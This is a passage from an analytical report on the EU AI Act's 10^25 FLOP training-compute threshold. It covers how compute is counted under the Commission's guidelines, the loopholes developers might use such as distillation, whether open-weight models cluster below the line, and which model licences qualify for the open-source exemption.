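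Private synthetic data can therefore take a model over the threshold, especially if the developer filters it heavily. If the developer kept one sample in ten, generation alone would use 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers that want to use a lot of generated data and stay below the threshold have a reason to use a small teacher model or to filter less.

Developers could also publish their synthetic data. The European Commission excludes public synthetic data from the compute count because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. That reasoning hardly applies to a developer that generated the data itself, but the exclusion has no exception for this case. If the Commission accepts the literal reading, developers can lower their count by publishing this data, which the open-source exemption does not require.

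Two cases are harder to count. In one form of distillation, the teacher model generates no new text. It processes the student's training text and outputs probabilities for each next token, which the student is trained to match. The annex does not mention these forward passes, but they probably count under the general rule because they contribute to the student's capabilities. A 300-billion-parameter teacher that does this for all 30 trillion tokens uses 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The other case is a developer that buys outputs from another company's model through an API. The developer should count the compute used to generate them, but may have to guess the model's size.

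### Is a distilled model a new model?

The main text of the guidelines is hard to reconcile with the exclusion for parent models. There, the European Commission interprets "model" broadly, so that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run and anything the provider later develops from that run is still the same model. The Commission did so partly because techniques such as distillation make it difficult to say where one model ends and another begins.

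On this view, a small model that a company distils from its own flagship might legally count as a later stage of the flagship. If the flagship is a systemic-risk model, the small one would be too, even if its own training took little compute. An open licence would then not exempt the company from any of its duties for the small model.

The annex suggests a different answer, because it excludes the parent's training compute "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model". The drafters had evidently considered cases where the parent and student are legally the same model, and still did not want to count the parent's training. But if the two are the same model, the parent's training updated that model's parameters, and the annex requires providers to include any compute that did so.

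Perhaps the best way to reconcile these passages is to ask whether the student had its own large pre-training run, which the guidelines describe as the foundational training on a large amount of data that builds a model's general capabilities. The student in the example clearly had one, since it was trained from scratch on 30 trillion tokens, but a model made by shrinking a flagship and briefly retraining it did not. The Commission has not confirmed this reading, so a company that sells a large closed model takes some legal risk if it gives away a small one distilled from it.

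The problem mostly concerns companies that distil their own models, because the lifecycle rule covers only work by the provider or on its behalf. A competitor that trains a new network on the flagship's outputs is developing its own model, whereas the one-third rule covers companies that modify someone else's. A start-up could therefore face less legal risk under the AI Act from distilling a rival's model than the rival would, although the rival's terms of service may forbid it.

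### The 30% margin

In their best judgement, providers' estimates need to be accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A developer that reports 9.9 × 10^24 could therefore have used almost 1.3 × 10^25 and still be within the margin. To be sure of staying below the threshold despite an error of that size, it would have to keep its estimate to at most 7.7 × 10^24. For the model with 40 billion active parameters, this lowers the limit from 42 trillion tokens to 32 trillion.

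A small error in estimating utilisation can put a training run on the wrong side of the 10^25 line. A run of 6.5 million H100-hours uses 1.16 × 10^25 FLOP at 50% utilisation and 9.3 × 10^24 at 40%. The developer can measure utilisation, but outsiders usually can't. The European Commission assumes 50% in its examples.

The margin is meant for honest uncertainty, such as when a provider estimates compute before training has finished. It doesn't raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10^25. Providers have to document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, so a developer that always picks the assumption that gives the lowest result would leave a record of it. The guidelines don't cover the case where an honest estimate is below the threshold but the true figure is above it. Article 51 refers to the compute actually used, so the presumption would probably apply, and the provider's good faith would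 mainly affect the size of any fine.

### What makes it hard to stay below

The European Commission expects providers to estimate cumulative compute before the large pre-training run begins, because they have to allocate chips in advance anyway. If the estimate is over the threshold, the provider has two weeks from then to notify the Commission. In the notification, the provider has to give the compute to two significant figures and explain how it arrived at that number.

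Developers whose estimates are below the threshold must keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's lifecycle, including after release. If the developer in the example trains its model on 35 trillion tokens, it uses 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. If it then publishes improved versions, each trained on 2 trillion more tokens, the fourth update brings the total to 1.03 × 10^25, and the model would lose the open-source exemption while already in public use. Starting a new pre-training run would reset the count, but that is expensive.

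Some developers just above the threshold may prefer to contest the presumption that their model poses systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof, and its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It should supply benchmark results, or forecast results if the model is unfinished, and the European Commission strongly advises adding details such as the model's architecture, size and training data. Promising to mitigate the risks is not enough, because in the Commission's view a model that needs mitigation still poses systemic risk, and mitigation is one of the provider's obligations under Article 55.

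The European Commission decides a challenge by comparing the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification and considering how far its compute exceeds the threshold. In early 2025, 25 models were already above 10^25, so a model that barely passes that line in late 2026 is probably well behind the leaders and has a reasonable case. This weakens the incentive to cut a training run's compute to stay below the threshold. But the duties apply while the Commission decides, and even after a successful challenge the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

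If a provider crosses the threshold without notifying the European Commission, the Commission may designate the model as posing systemic risk once it learns of it, according to the legal text on the Commission's *Article 52* page. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition for systemic risk, and the Commission can fine the provider for failing to notify.

Misreporting the figures is risky too, because the Commission can fine companies for false, incomplete or misleading answers to its requests for information (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The first requests went to more than 30 providers, mainly companies that had not yet been in informal contact with the AI Office. The AI Office has also set up a whistleblower tool, according to Mätzler. The tool may matter more for compute than for other duties, because a developer's engineers know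 how many chips a run used and for how long.

### Designation below the threshold

When the Commission designates a model below 10^25, it uses the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which go beyond compute and which it can change by delegated act. In explaining how the Act applies to AI agents, the Commission has said that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to particular models held only its second regular meeting on 23 November 2026, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

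If a model trained below the threshold is designated, the extra duties begin only when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider keeps the full benefit of the exemption until then and is not in breach for having not met those duties earlier. A developer that fears designation therefore has little reason to take them on early.

Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of systemic-risk models, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, neither a list nor an official designation appears to be public. One law firm's website mentions a decision on three models in May 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have confirmed it. Work on the systemic-risk criteria is also a low priority for the Commission in 2026, so developers below the threshold probably see designation as unlikely unless their model attracts a lot of attention.

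### Obeying the letter of the threshold

Yew and colleagues call conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion "avoision". The conduct must comply with the letter of the law, defeat the law's purpose and make economic sense for the firm. They compare it to how Chrysler designed a 2001 vehicle to count as a light truck under American environmental rules, which exempted it from stricter requirements for passenger cars.

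They expect three kinds of "FLOP-gaming" under the AI Act. Developers might train small models that perform as well as large ones, distil models below the threshold from models above it, or spread training over so many devices that nobody can easily measure the total. They also suggest developers could choose or manipulate capability tests to make their models look weaker.

The paper appeared in June 2025, a month before the guidelines, and the annex affects these predictions differently. Spreading out the training no longer looks like much of an excuse for not estimating compute, because the formula 6 · P · D needs only the model's size and the number of training tokens. A developer should know both at least roughly, wherever the computation takes place. Distillation, however, has become a safer strategy, since the annex expressly excludes the parent model's training.

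*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) quantifies the effect of several techniques that let developers get more capability from less training compute. The paper, which predates the guidelines, covers the AI Act and a since-revoked US executive order that set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations.

| Technique | Estimated effect | Treatment in the guidelines |
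|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | About 2% better performance once it reaches 14.4% of the original training compute | Counts in full |
| Distillation and other reuse of a trained model | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Existing weights and private generated data count, but not the training of a distillation parent |
| Model expansion (adding parameters to a trained model and training it further) | 20–76% less training compute | Training of the original weights counts, with no adjustment for the saving |
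| More computation for each answer | 100 to 1,000 times more can replace about 99% of training compute | Ordinary use of a released model does not count |

The last technique could matter a great deal for open models. If these estimates hold, a model trained with about 10^23 FLOP could match one trained with 10^25 when its users use a hundred to a thousand times more computation on each answer. The developer of an open-weight model does not pay for that computation and cannot limit it. Few people would pay for this much computation to answer everyday questions, but someone with one valuable or dangerous problem to solve might.

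Pistillo and Villalobos are cautious about their figures, which come from experiments that other researchers designed for different purposes. They also cite two stronger critics of thresholds. Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argues that thresholds don't account for the many techniques that greatly improve performance without adding to training compute. Sandra Wachter, a legal scholar, argues that the EU's threshold encourages providers to optimise models to fall below it without necessarily making them less dangerous.

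### How strong is the criticism?

Critics are right that training compute can be a poor guide to a model's capabilities, and the European Commission also calls it an imperfect proxy. The Commission prefers it for now because it combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number that providers can estimate fairly easily. Benchmarks measure capability more directly, but a developer can't know the results before training, when it is supposed to decide under the Act whether to notify the Commission.

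It is harder to show that firms exploit the threshold on purpose. Developers would distil models and use mixture-of-experts designs even without the AI Act, because small models are cheaper to run and mixture-of-experts models cost less to train. A developer that reaches a given capability with 5 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 2 × 10^25 saves perhaps three quarters of its computing bill, which would usually be worth far more than avoiding the Act's duties. Yew and colleagues acknowledge finding little documentation of avoision under the Act so far. They add that courts might reject some of the strategies, and that loopholes sometimes lead to useful innovation.

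There is also a case for excluding the teacher's training compute, the exclusion that helps distillation most. If a teacher's training counted in full, every model distilled from a teacher above 10^25 would be presumed to pose systemic risk, even one small enough to run on a phone. Its developer would have to rebut the presumption or meet duties designed for the most advanced models. Many developers also couldn't calculate the total, because companies often keep their models' training compute secret. The exclusion avoids these problems, but it also lets a developer with a very strong teacher produce a strong student without counting the teacher's training.

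A developer that uses distillation to stay below the threshold needs access to a teacher model trained above it. Training the teacher itself means paying for a run above the threshold, and whether separate duties apply to that model depends on whether it reaches the EU market. Distillation therefore does little to help a company avoid the cost of a large run, but it may suit one that already has a large model and wants an exempt open model alongside it. The broad definition of a model's lifecycle also poses the greatest risk to that kind of company.

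### Proposed repairs

Pistillo and Villalobos want to keep compute thresholds but correct how compute is counted. For reused models, they recommend that the EU consider a compute saving of up to ten times. If the EU assumed the full tenfold saving, a distilled model would count as over the threshold once its own training passed 10^24 FLOP. A model with 40 billion active parameters reaches that point after training on 4.2 trillion tokens. But ten is the top of their range, and using it for every distilled model would catch many that gained much less from their teachers. A smaller multiplier would miss the models that gained most.

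Their correction for model expansion has a similar problem. If expansion saves 20%, a model expanded using 8 × 10^24 FLOP is equivalent to one trained from scratch with 10^25, but if it saves 76%, the equivalent figure is only 2.4 × 10^24. They also recommend taking inference into account, which would be difficult for an open-weight model because the developer doesn't know how much computation users will spend on each answer.

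Yew and colleagues put more weight on outside checks. They suggest that independent third parties could assess risks, and that technical standards could specify how to count compute in decentralised training and which benchmarks give meaningful results. Official checks on compute figures, which the open letter of November 2026 called for, would catch a developer that misreports them but would not affect one that distils from a large teacher model and reports everything correctly.

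The Commission could use its existing powers to deal with that developer, either by adding capability benchmarks to the compute test through a delegated act or by designating strong models below the threshold one at a time. Raising the threshold, as France and Germany want, would keep the distillation gap and extend it to larger models. Benchmarks would track capability more closely than any correction to how compute is counted, but a developer could not then tell from its training plans alone whether its model will qualify for the exemption.

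## Whether open models cluster below the line

If developers reduce training compute to stay under 10^25 FLOP, more open models than expected should fall just below the line and fewer just above it. Economists call this pattern bunching and use it to measure how firms respond to legal thresholds. Open models show no sign of bunching so far, but there are too few of them to rule out a small effect.

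### How economists detect bunching

In France, many labour laws start to apply when a firm has 50 employees. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution*, studied the effect of this threshold using data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007. Far more firms have 49 employees than 50. They estimated from the distortion in firm sizes that the cost of the rules is equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

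The simplest way to measure bunching is to count the firms of each size, fit a smooth curve to the counts well away from 50, and extend the curve across the threshold. The excess is then

B = Σ (n_j − m_j)

where n_j is the actual number of firms with j employees, m_j is the number the curve predicts, and the sum covers the sizes just below 50. The same sum for sizes just above 50 should be negative, because the extra firms with 49 employees would otherwise have been larger. The width of the gap shows how much the rules cost. A firm that would ideally have 52 employees loses little by stopping at 49, but one that would ideally have 200 gives up far more than it saves.

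For AI models, the earlier cost estimates imply a narrow gap between 10^25 and about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, with the models that would have fallen in that range appearing just below 10^25 instead. If crossing the threshold costs €5 million rather than about €1 million, the gap could extend to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Cautious developers might stop at 7.7 × 10^24 FLOP to allow for a 30% error in their compute estimates.

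### American and European models

Few developers publish their training compute, but many publish the number of active parameters (P) and training tokens (D), so compute can be estimated as 6 · P · D. Eric Tramel, who tracks the training data of open-weight models, has collected both numbers for many of the main releases up to February 2026. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates compute from hardware, cost or benchmark scores. Sebastian Raschka, who compares model architectures, lists the size of Nemotron 3 Ultra. For Inkling, an American model released in July 2026, the parameter count comes from Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) and the token count from Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines*.

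In the table, "calculated" means the developer disclosed both parameter and token counts, and "estimated" means Epoch AI inferred the compute. A dash means the row's source gives no figure. Where the token count is unknown, the compute column gives the number of tokens at which the model would reach the line.

| Model | Weights released | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
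|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 (xAI) | Mar 2024 | 79B | undisclosed | reaches line at 21T tokens | Size from Tramel |
| Llama 3 70B (Meta) | Apr 2024 | 70B | 15T | 6.3 × 10^24 | Calculated; matches Epoch AI |
| Nemotron-4 340B (NVIDIA) | Jun 2024 | 340B | – | 1.8 × 10^25 | Estimated, high precision; Epoch AI |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google) | Jun 2024 | 27B | 13T | 2.1 × 10^24 | Calculated; Tramel |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | Jul 2024 | 405B | 15.6T | 3.8 × 10^25 | Calculated; Tramel |
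| Mistral Large 2 (France) | Jul 2024 | 123B | undisclosed | 2.1 × 10^25 | Estimated, low precision; Epoch AI |
| EuroLLM-9B (EU consortium) | Dec 2024 | 9B | 4T | 2.2 × 10^23 | Calculated; developers' figures |
| OLMo 2 32B (Allen Institute for AI) | Early 2025 | 32B | 6T | 1.2 × 10^24 | Calculated; Tramel |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | Mar 2025 | 27B | 14T | 2.3 × 10^24 | Calculated; Tramel |
| Llama 4 Scout (Meta) | Apr 2025 | 17B | 40T | 4.1 × 10^24 | Calculated; Tramel |
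| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | Apr 2025 | 17B | 22T | 2.2 × 10^24 | Calculated; Tramel |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | Aug 2025 | – | – | 4.9 × 10^24 | Estimated, "confident"; Epoch AI |
| Grok-2 (xAI) | Aug 2025 | – | – | 3.0 × 10^25 | Estimated, high precision; Epoch AI |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | Sep 2025 | 70B | 15T | 6.3 × 10^24 | Calculated; developers' figures |
| OLMo 3 32B (Allen Institute for AI) | Nov 2025 | 32B | 6T | 1.2 × 10^24 | Calculated; Tramel |
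| Mistral Large 3 (France) | Dec 2025 | 41B | undisclosed | reaches line at 41T tokens | Developer's figure for size |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (NVIDIA) | Dec 2025 | 3.5B | 25T | 5.3 × 10^23 | Calculated; Tramel |
| Gemma 4 31B (Google) | Apr 2026 | 31B | – | reaches line at 54T tokens | Size from Epoch AI |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra (NVIDIA) | 2026 | 55B | – | reaches line at 30T tokens | Size from Raschka |
| Inkling (Thinking Machines Lab) | Jul 2026 | 41B | 45T | 1.1 × 10^25 | Calculated; Thinking Machines Lab and Hugging Face |

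OpenEuroLLM, an EU-funded consortium that started work in 2025, is missing because Tramel's tracker lists no flagship model from it.

NVIDIA, Meta and Mistral each published a model above the line in June or July 2024. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the next newly trained model in the table with an estimate above the line, Inkling, came two years later. xAI published Grok-2's weights in August 2025 but had trained the model about a year earlier. Mistral Large 3 and Nemotron 3 Ultra might also be above the line.

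The timing of Meta's drop in training compute fits a response to the law, but the drop was larger than Meta needed to stay below the threshold. Its largest Llama 3.1 model used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta could have used more than twice as much compute on Llama 4 Scout, or four times as much on Llama 4 Maverick, and still stayed below the threshold. Google's Gemma models were small before the Act and used almost the same compute afterwards.

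Of the models in this table newly trained since the Act, only Apertus used between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP of training compute. ETH Zurich and EPFL, the Swiss universities that built it with the national supercomputing centre, said they had taken the Act's transparency rules into account. However, those rules apply both above and below the line, and Apertus has the same parameter and token counts as Llama 3 70B, which Meta released before the Act entered into force.

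### Chinese models in the same range

The Act also covers Chinese developers, but they have less reason to plan around it because the EU has little control over weights that people have already copied. CEPS (2026) argues that enforcement against DeepSeek showed how little the duty to appoint a representative achieves in such cases. If the EU threshold were limiting the size of open models, Chinese models should be larger than American and European ones, or at least exceed the threshold more often.

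The figures for DeepSeek's newest models come from its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Those for two models from the start-up Moonshot AI come from the technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) and the model card for *Kimi K3*.

| Model | Weights released | Active parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 21B | 8.1T | 1.0 × 10^24 | Calculated; Tramel |
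| Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba) | Sep 2024 | 72B | 18T | 7.8 × 10^24 | Calculated; Tramel |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Dec 2024 | 37B | 14.8T | 3.3 × 10^24 | Calculated; Tramel |
| MiniMax-01 | Jan 2025 | 46B | 12T | 3.3 × 10^24 | Calculated; Tramel |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | Spring 2025 | 22B | 36T | 4.8 × 10^24 | Calculated; Tramel |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | Jul 2025 | 32B | 15.5T | 3.0 × 10^24 | Calculated; *Kimi K2* |
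| GLM-4.5 (Zhipu AI) | Jul 2025 | 32B | 23T | 4.4 × 10^24 | Calculated; Tramel |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | Jan 2026 | 32B | 30.5T | 5.9 × 10^24 | Calculated; Tramel |
| GLM-5 (Zhipu AI) | Feb 2026 | 40B | 28.5T | 6.8 × 10^24 | Calculated; Tramel |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Apr 2026 | 13B | 32T | 2.5 × 10^24 | Calculated; *DeepSeek-V4* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Apr 2026 | 49B | 33T | 9.7 × 10^24 | Calculated; *DeepSeek-V4* |
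| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Jul 2026 | 104B | – | reaches line at 16T tokens | Size from Moonshot AI |

The Chinese models are in the same range but tend to be closer to the line. Among models published since the Act entered into force, the median estimate is about 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for Chinese models and 2.3 × 10^24 for American and European models, excluding Grok-2. Four of these Chinese models fall between 5 × 10^24 and 10^25, compared with one of the others. This makes the EU rules a poor explanation for why open models have stayed below the line.

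The Chinese models also show developers approaching the line simply by scaling up. DeepSeek's largest model used about 10^24 FLOP in May 2024, about 3 × 10^24 in December 2024 and almost 10^25 in April 2026. If the line were holding developers back, successive models would stall just below it, but Moonshot AI has probably crossed it already. Its Kimi K3 would have used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP if it was trained on as many tokens as Kimi K2, and 1.9 × 10^25 if it was trained on as many as K2.5. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, in the newsletter genaiassembling, Moonshot's report also argues for more pre-training. Moonshot's view is that open developers had put most of their effort into post-training and computation at the time of use, and that their base models had got stuck at around a trillion parameters.

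Chinese developers are an imperfect control group because American export controls limit their access to advanced chips, which could also keep their models small. The two groups' models could then fall in the same range by coincidence, with chip access limiting one group and EU law the other. But anyone who credits EU law would still have to explain why Meta stopped so far short of the line.

### How much so small a sample can show

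The two tables contain 20 models with estimates between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. If developers ignored the threshold and models continued above it at the same density on a logarithmic scale, the expected number between 10^25 and 1.2 × 10^25 would be 20 × log10(1.2), or about 1.6. One model, Inkling, has an estimate in that range. The range just below the line that is equally wide on the logarithmic scale, from 8.3 × 10^24 to 10^25, also contains one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

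The numbers on the two sides are equal, but even a difference would have been weak evidence. With 1.6 models expected in the gap, it would be empty by chance about 20% of the time. For American and European models alone, 0.7 are expected, and the gap would be empty about half the time. An empty gap would be unusual (a chance of about 5%) only if about three models were expected in it. That would take about 38 models per tenfold range of compute, four times as many as the table has for American and European developers. These estimates also assume that the number of models per tenfold range is constant, which overstates the number expected in the gap because large training runs are rarer than small ones.

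Errors in the estimates would blur any gap. The formula 6 · P · D is usually close for pre-training but leaves out later training and some of the computation for long texts. Estimates from benchmark scores are much less accurate. Epoch AI tested its benchmark method on models whose compute it knew and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method gave 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for Qwen2.5 72B, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so it put the model on the wrong side of the line. In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above the line and another 22 that it thought were below but could not confidently rule out.

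The tables are also not a random sample. They over-represent well-known models whose developers publish details, and a developer deliberately staying below the line might prefer not to publish any. The data are therefore evidence against a large effect, such as most Western developers stopping at 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but they cannot show whether one or two training runs were scaled down to stay below the line.

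### Other explanations for these sizes

The switch to mixture-of-experts designs accounts for much of the fall in compute since 2024. Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick each have about 400 billion parameters, but Maverick uses only 17 billion of them for each token. Meta trained Maverick on 40% more tokens with about a seventeenth of the compute. If Maverick had used all its parameters for every token, training it on the same data would have taken 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

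Developers also want models that are cheap to run, so they train smaller models for longer. This uses more training compute for a given level of capability, but each answer costs less. The Chinchilla scaling laws of 2022 suggest training on about 20 tokens per parameter to get the best model from a fixed compute budget. At 10^25 FLOP, that means a model with about 290 billion parameters trained on 5.8 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 670 tokens per active parameter and Inkling about 1,100. The best ratio is different for mixture-of-experts models, but probably not by enough to explain these figures. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of data to active parameters in open models has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. If the EU's compute count were the main constraint, it should have pushed developers toward lower ratios.

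The technical reports support this. DeepSeek emphasises that V4-Pro needs only 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor at a context of a million tokens, although it has more active parameters. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka sees the same trend towards less computation for inference in Kimi K3 and Nemotron 3.

Many developers also lack the compute to reach the EU threshold. The South Korean *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 33 billion active parameters, built for a government programme on sovereign AI. Its developers had 512 NVIDIA B200 chips for about 70 days and chose the architecture to fit the compute they calculated this would give them. At 50% utilisation and with 16-bit arithmetic, those chips would deliver about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP in that time, and would need about 200 days to reach the threshold. The Japanese *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026)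 describes two smaller models, each trained on 10.5 trillion tokens. Training the larger one used about 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth of the threshold.

Limited budgets probably explain EuroLLM and OLMo as well. They cannot explain the choices of Meta, Google or OpenAI, which had enough chips for much larger runs. Meta, for example, was training Llama 4 Behemoth, the teacher model for the smaller Llama 4 models, with an estimated 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

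For those companies, what users can run may matter more. A model with about 30 billion parameters fits on a single powerful graphics card once its weights are compressed, and several recent open models are about that size, including Gemma 4 31B and Meta's Muse Glimmer 30B. Even if Muse Glimmer uses all its parameters for every token, it would reach the line only after training on about 56 trillion tokens, more than any known total in the tables. Inkling needs at least 600 GB of graphics memory when compressed and 2 TB when uncompressed. A company that releases small models for people to run on their own machines and sells access to larger ones will keep its open models below 10^25 even without an EU threshold.

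### The two models closest to the line

DeepSeek-V4-Pro looks most like a model whose training was scaled down to stay below the threshold. Its pre-training used about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, 3% below the threshold of 10^25. Even if the published figures were rounded down from 49.5 billion parameters and 33.5 trillion tokens, the total would be slightly less than 10^25.

However, pre-training is only part of the count. The remaining 3 × 10^23 FLOP would allow about 760 billion tokens of reinforcement learning, counting the compute for both generating each token and training on it. DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then distilled them into one model. It could exclude the compute used to train the specialists, because they are distillation parents, but the final model's training would count, as would probably the specialists' scoring of its outputs. The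 formula also omits some of the compute for processing long texts, and DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on sequences of up to a million tokens. The true total could therefore be on either side of the line, whereas a developer carefully aiming to stay below it would probably have left a larger margin.

Inkling's pre-training used 6 × 41 billion × 45 trillion = 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, 11% over the line. Thinking Machines Lab could have got below it by leaving out about 4.4 trillion tokens, just under a tenth of its data. According to the earlier estimates, trimming a run of this size would have roughly broken even or saved money, but the developer evidently didn't trim it, or didn't trim it enough.

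Later training makes the overshoot larger. Raschka reports that most of the post-training compute went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks. These attempts added about 1% to the total compute if they averaged 10,000 tokens each, and about 9% if they averaged 100,000. The developer also fine-tuned the model on synthetic data from other open models, including Kimi K2.5. The compute used to generate that data counts too if the data is private.

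Inkling is the clearest evidence against the idea that developers deliberately keep open models below the line. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, let its new open model exceed the threshold by an amount small enough to trim. However, one company's choice is not enough to establish what others do, and the company may have expected to rebut the presumption of systemic risk. In its model card, it describes Inkling as "materially below frontier capabilities" in tests related to loss of control. The European Commission asks for this sort of comparison when a provider challenges the presumption.

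### What developers have said about the line

No developer appears to have said publicly that it limited a training run because of the EU threshold. Official records are little help, because the public cannot see providers' notifications to the Commission, and a provider that stays below the threshold does not have to file one.

Public documents show that some developers think about the Act, but reveal little about the threshold. Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026) uses the EU's template, gives 15 July 2026 as the date Inkling entered the EU market and names an authorised representative. A fully exempt open model would not need a representative. The company may have appointed one because it counted Inkling as above the threshold, though the model card gives no figure for training compute. It also sells a fine-tuning service for Inkling,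 so it may not have wanted to rely on an exemption that bars monetisation.

DeepSeek (2026) also published documentation that describes V4 as "a general-purpose AI model", the Act's term. The documentation's headings follow those of the Code of Practice's form for documenting models, so DeepSeek seems to pay some attention to EU law, which weakens the comparison with China a little. The documentation doesn't give training compute either, but under the Code's form, providers report that figure only to the authorities.

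Industry groups and companies care where the threshold is set. At least one submission to the Commission in mid-2025 proposed raising it to 10^26, on the grounds that 10^25 would catch less capable models than the legislators intended. But lobbying for a higher threshold does not show that anyone trains below the current one, and a developer happy to stay below it would have less reason to lobby.

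Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, but note that this could be too high if the rules make companies less willing to release such models. Releases could fall without models clustering below that threshold. A developer put off by the rules might, for example, train a model at five times the threshold and publish no weights, or keep it out of the EU.

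## Choosing a licence: what qualifies and what developers changed

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP gets the exemption only if its licence qualifies, and in 2024 several of the best-known open-weight models had licences that did not. OpenAI, Mistral, Google, NVIDIA and Meta have since adopted permissive terms for at least some of their models, though none of them appears to have named the AI Act as a reason. In October 2026, Meta and Mistral published their largest open-weight models under licences that do not qualify.

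### What a licence may and may not contain

The licence tests are in the same July 2025 document as the rules for counting compute, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). They start from four rights, and a licence that lacks any of them fails:

- Access: anyone interested can obtain the model without paying.
- Use: the developer will not use its intellectual property rights to restrict what people do with the model, or charge them for it.
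- Modification: anyone can alter the model freely.
- Distribution: anyone can pass the model on, with or without changes.

The Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence: limiting use to non-commercial or research purposes, forbidding redistribution of the model or parts of it, imposing restrictions once a product reaches a certain number of users, and requiring a separate commercial licence for particular uses.

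A qualifying licence can require users to credit the developer and to share modified versions on the same or comparable terms. Developers may check the identity of people who download the model, as long as the checks do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. Developers may also ban uses that would pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the ban is proportionate and based on objective criteria.

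The safety exception is the hardest part to apply. The paragraph on use allows only restrictions on attribution and sharing terms, while a later paragraph also allows safety restrictions. The later paragraph probably prevails because it is more specific, but the Commission gives no examples of acceptable safety restrictions. A ban on designing biological weapons should qualify, but a ban on all medical uses would be much harder to defend.

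The developer also has to publish enough information for people to use the model, including at least its inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means of building it into a product. A good model card (the description that developers usually publish with the weights) would probably cover most of this.

### Free weights and paid services

Developers can lose the exemption without charging for the weights directly. Dual licensing, in which academics use the model for free and companies pay, counts as monetisation. So does offering the model only on the developer's own platform and charging for access or showing advertisements there. Collecting personal data in return for access also counts, unless the developer uses the data only for security. This rule might have applied to the form people had to fill in on Hugging Face before downloading recent Llama models,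 which asked for their date of birth, country and affiliation.

A company can keep the exemption and still sell hosting, support, plug-ins or a premium version with more features, as long as nobody has to buy them to use the free model. Mistral can therefore sell API access to an openly licensed model. Thinking Machines Lab's paid fine-tuning service for Inkling would not by itself have disqualified the model either.

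However, a developer that sells hosting for its openly licensed model may be undercut, because the licence also lets every other cloud provider host the same weights.

### How the licences in use fare

The Commission does not appear to have ruled publicly on any named licence, so the assessments below are interpretations of its guidelines. They consider only the licence, regardless of how much compute was used to train the model.

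| Licence | Deciding terms | Qualifies? |
|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0, MIT | Keep the copyright and licence notices | Yes |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | Permissive licence written for AI models | Yes |
| Llama community licence | Separate licence for companies with over 700 million monthly users | No |
| Gemma terms of use (Gemma 1 to 3) | Long list of prohibited uses | Probably not |
| NVIDIA Open Model License | Rights end if the user removes safety guardrails without replacing them | Uncertain |
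| Mistral Research License | Non-commercial research only; commercial licence sold separately | No |
| FLUX non-commercial licence | Non-commercial use only; commercial licence sold separately | No |
| Modified MIT (Kimi K2) | Very large products must display the model's name | Probably |
| Kimi K3 licence | Separate agreement above $20 million in revenue | No |
| Muse Model License (Meta) | Separate agreement for hosting companies above $20 million in revenue | No |
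| Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License | Separate licence for any company that sells model hosting | No |

The Llama licence is the easiest to judge, because the Commission lists a cap on monthly users as an example of a disqualifying restriction. Llama's cap of 700 million disqualifies it even though very few companies have that many users, because the test is whether anyone may use the model freely. Llama 4's licence also denies some rights to people and companies based in the EU, which would fail the access test too.

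Mistral's research licence allows people to redistribute the model if they include Mistral's agreement and an attribution notice, so it meets the condition on distribution but not the one on use. The terms for FLUX.1 [dev], an image model from the German company Black Forest Labs, also fail on use. They let users sell the images they make, but the test in the guidelines is what people may do with the model. The company's faster FLUX.1 [schnell] has an Apache licence, which qualifies.

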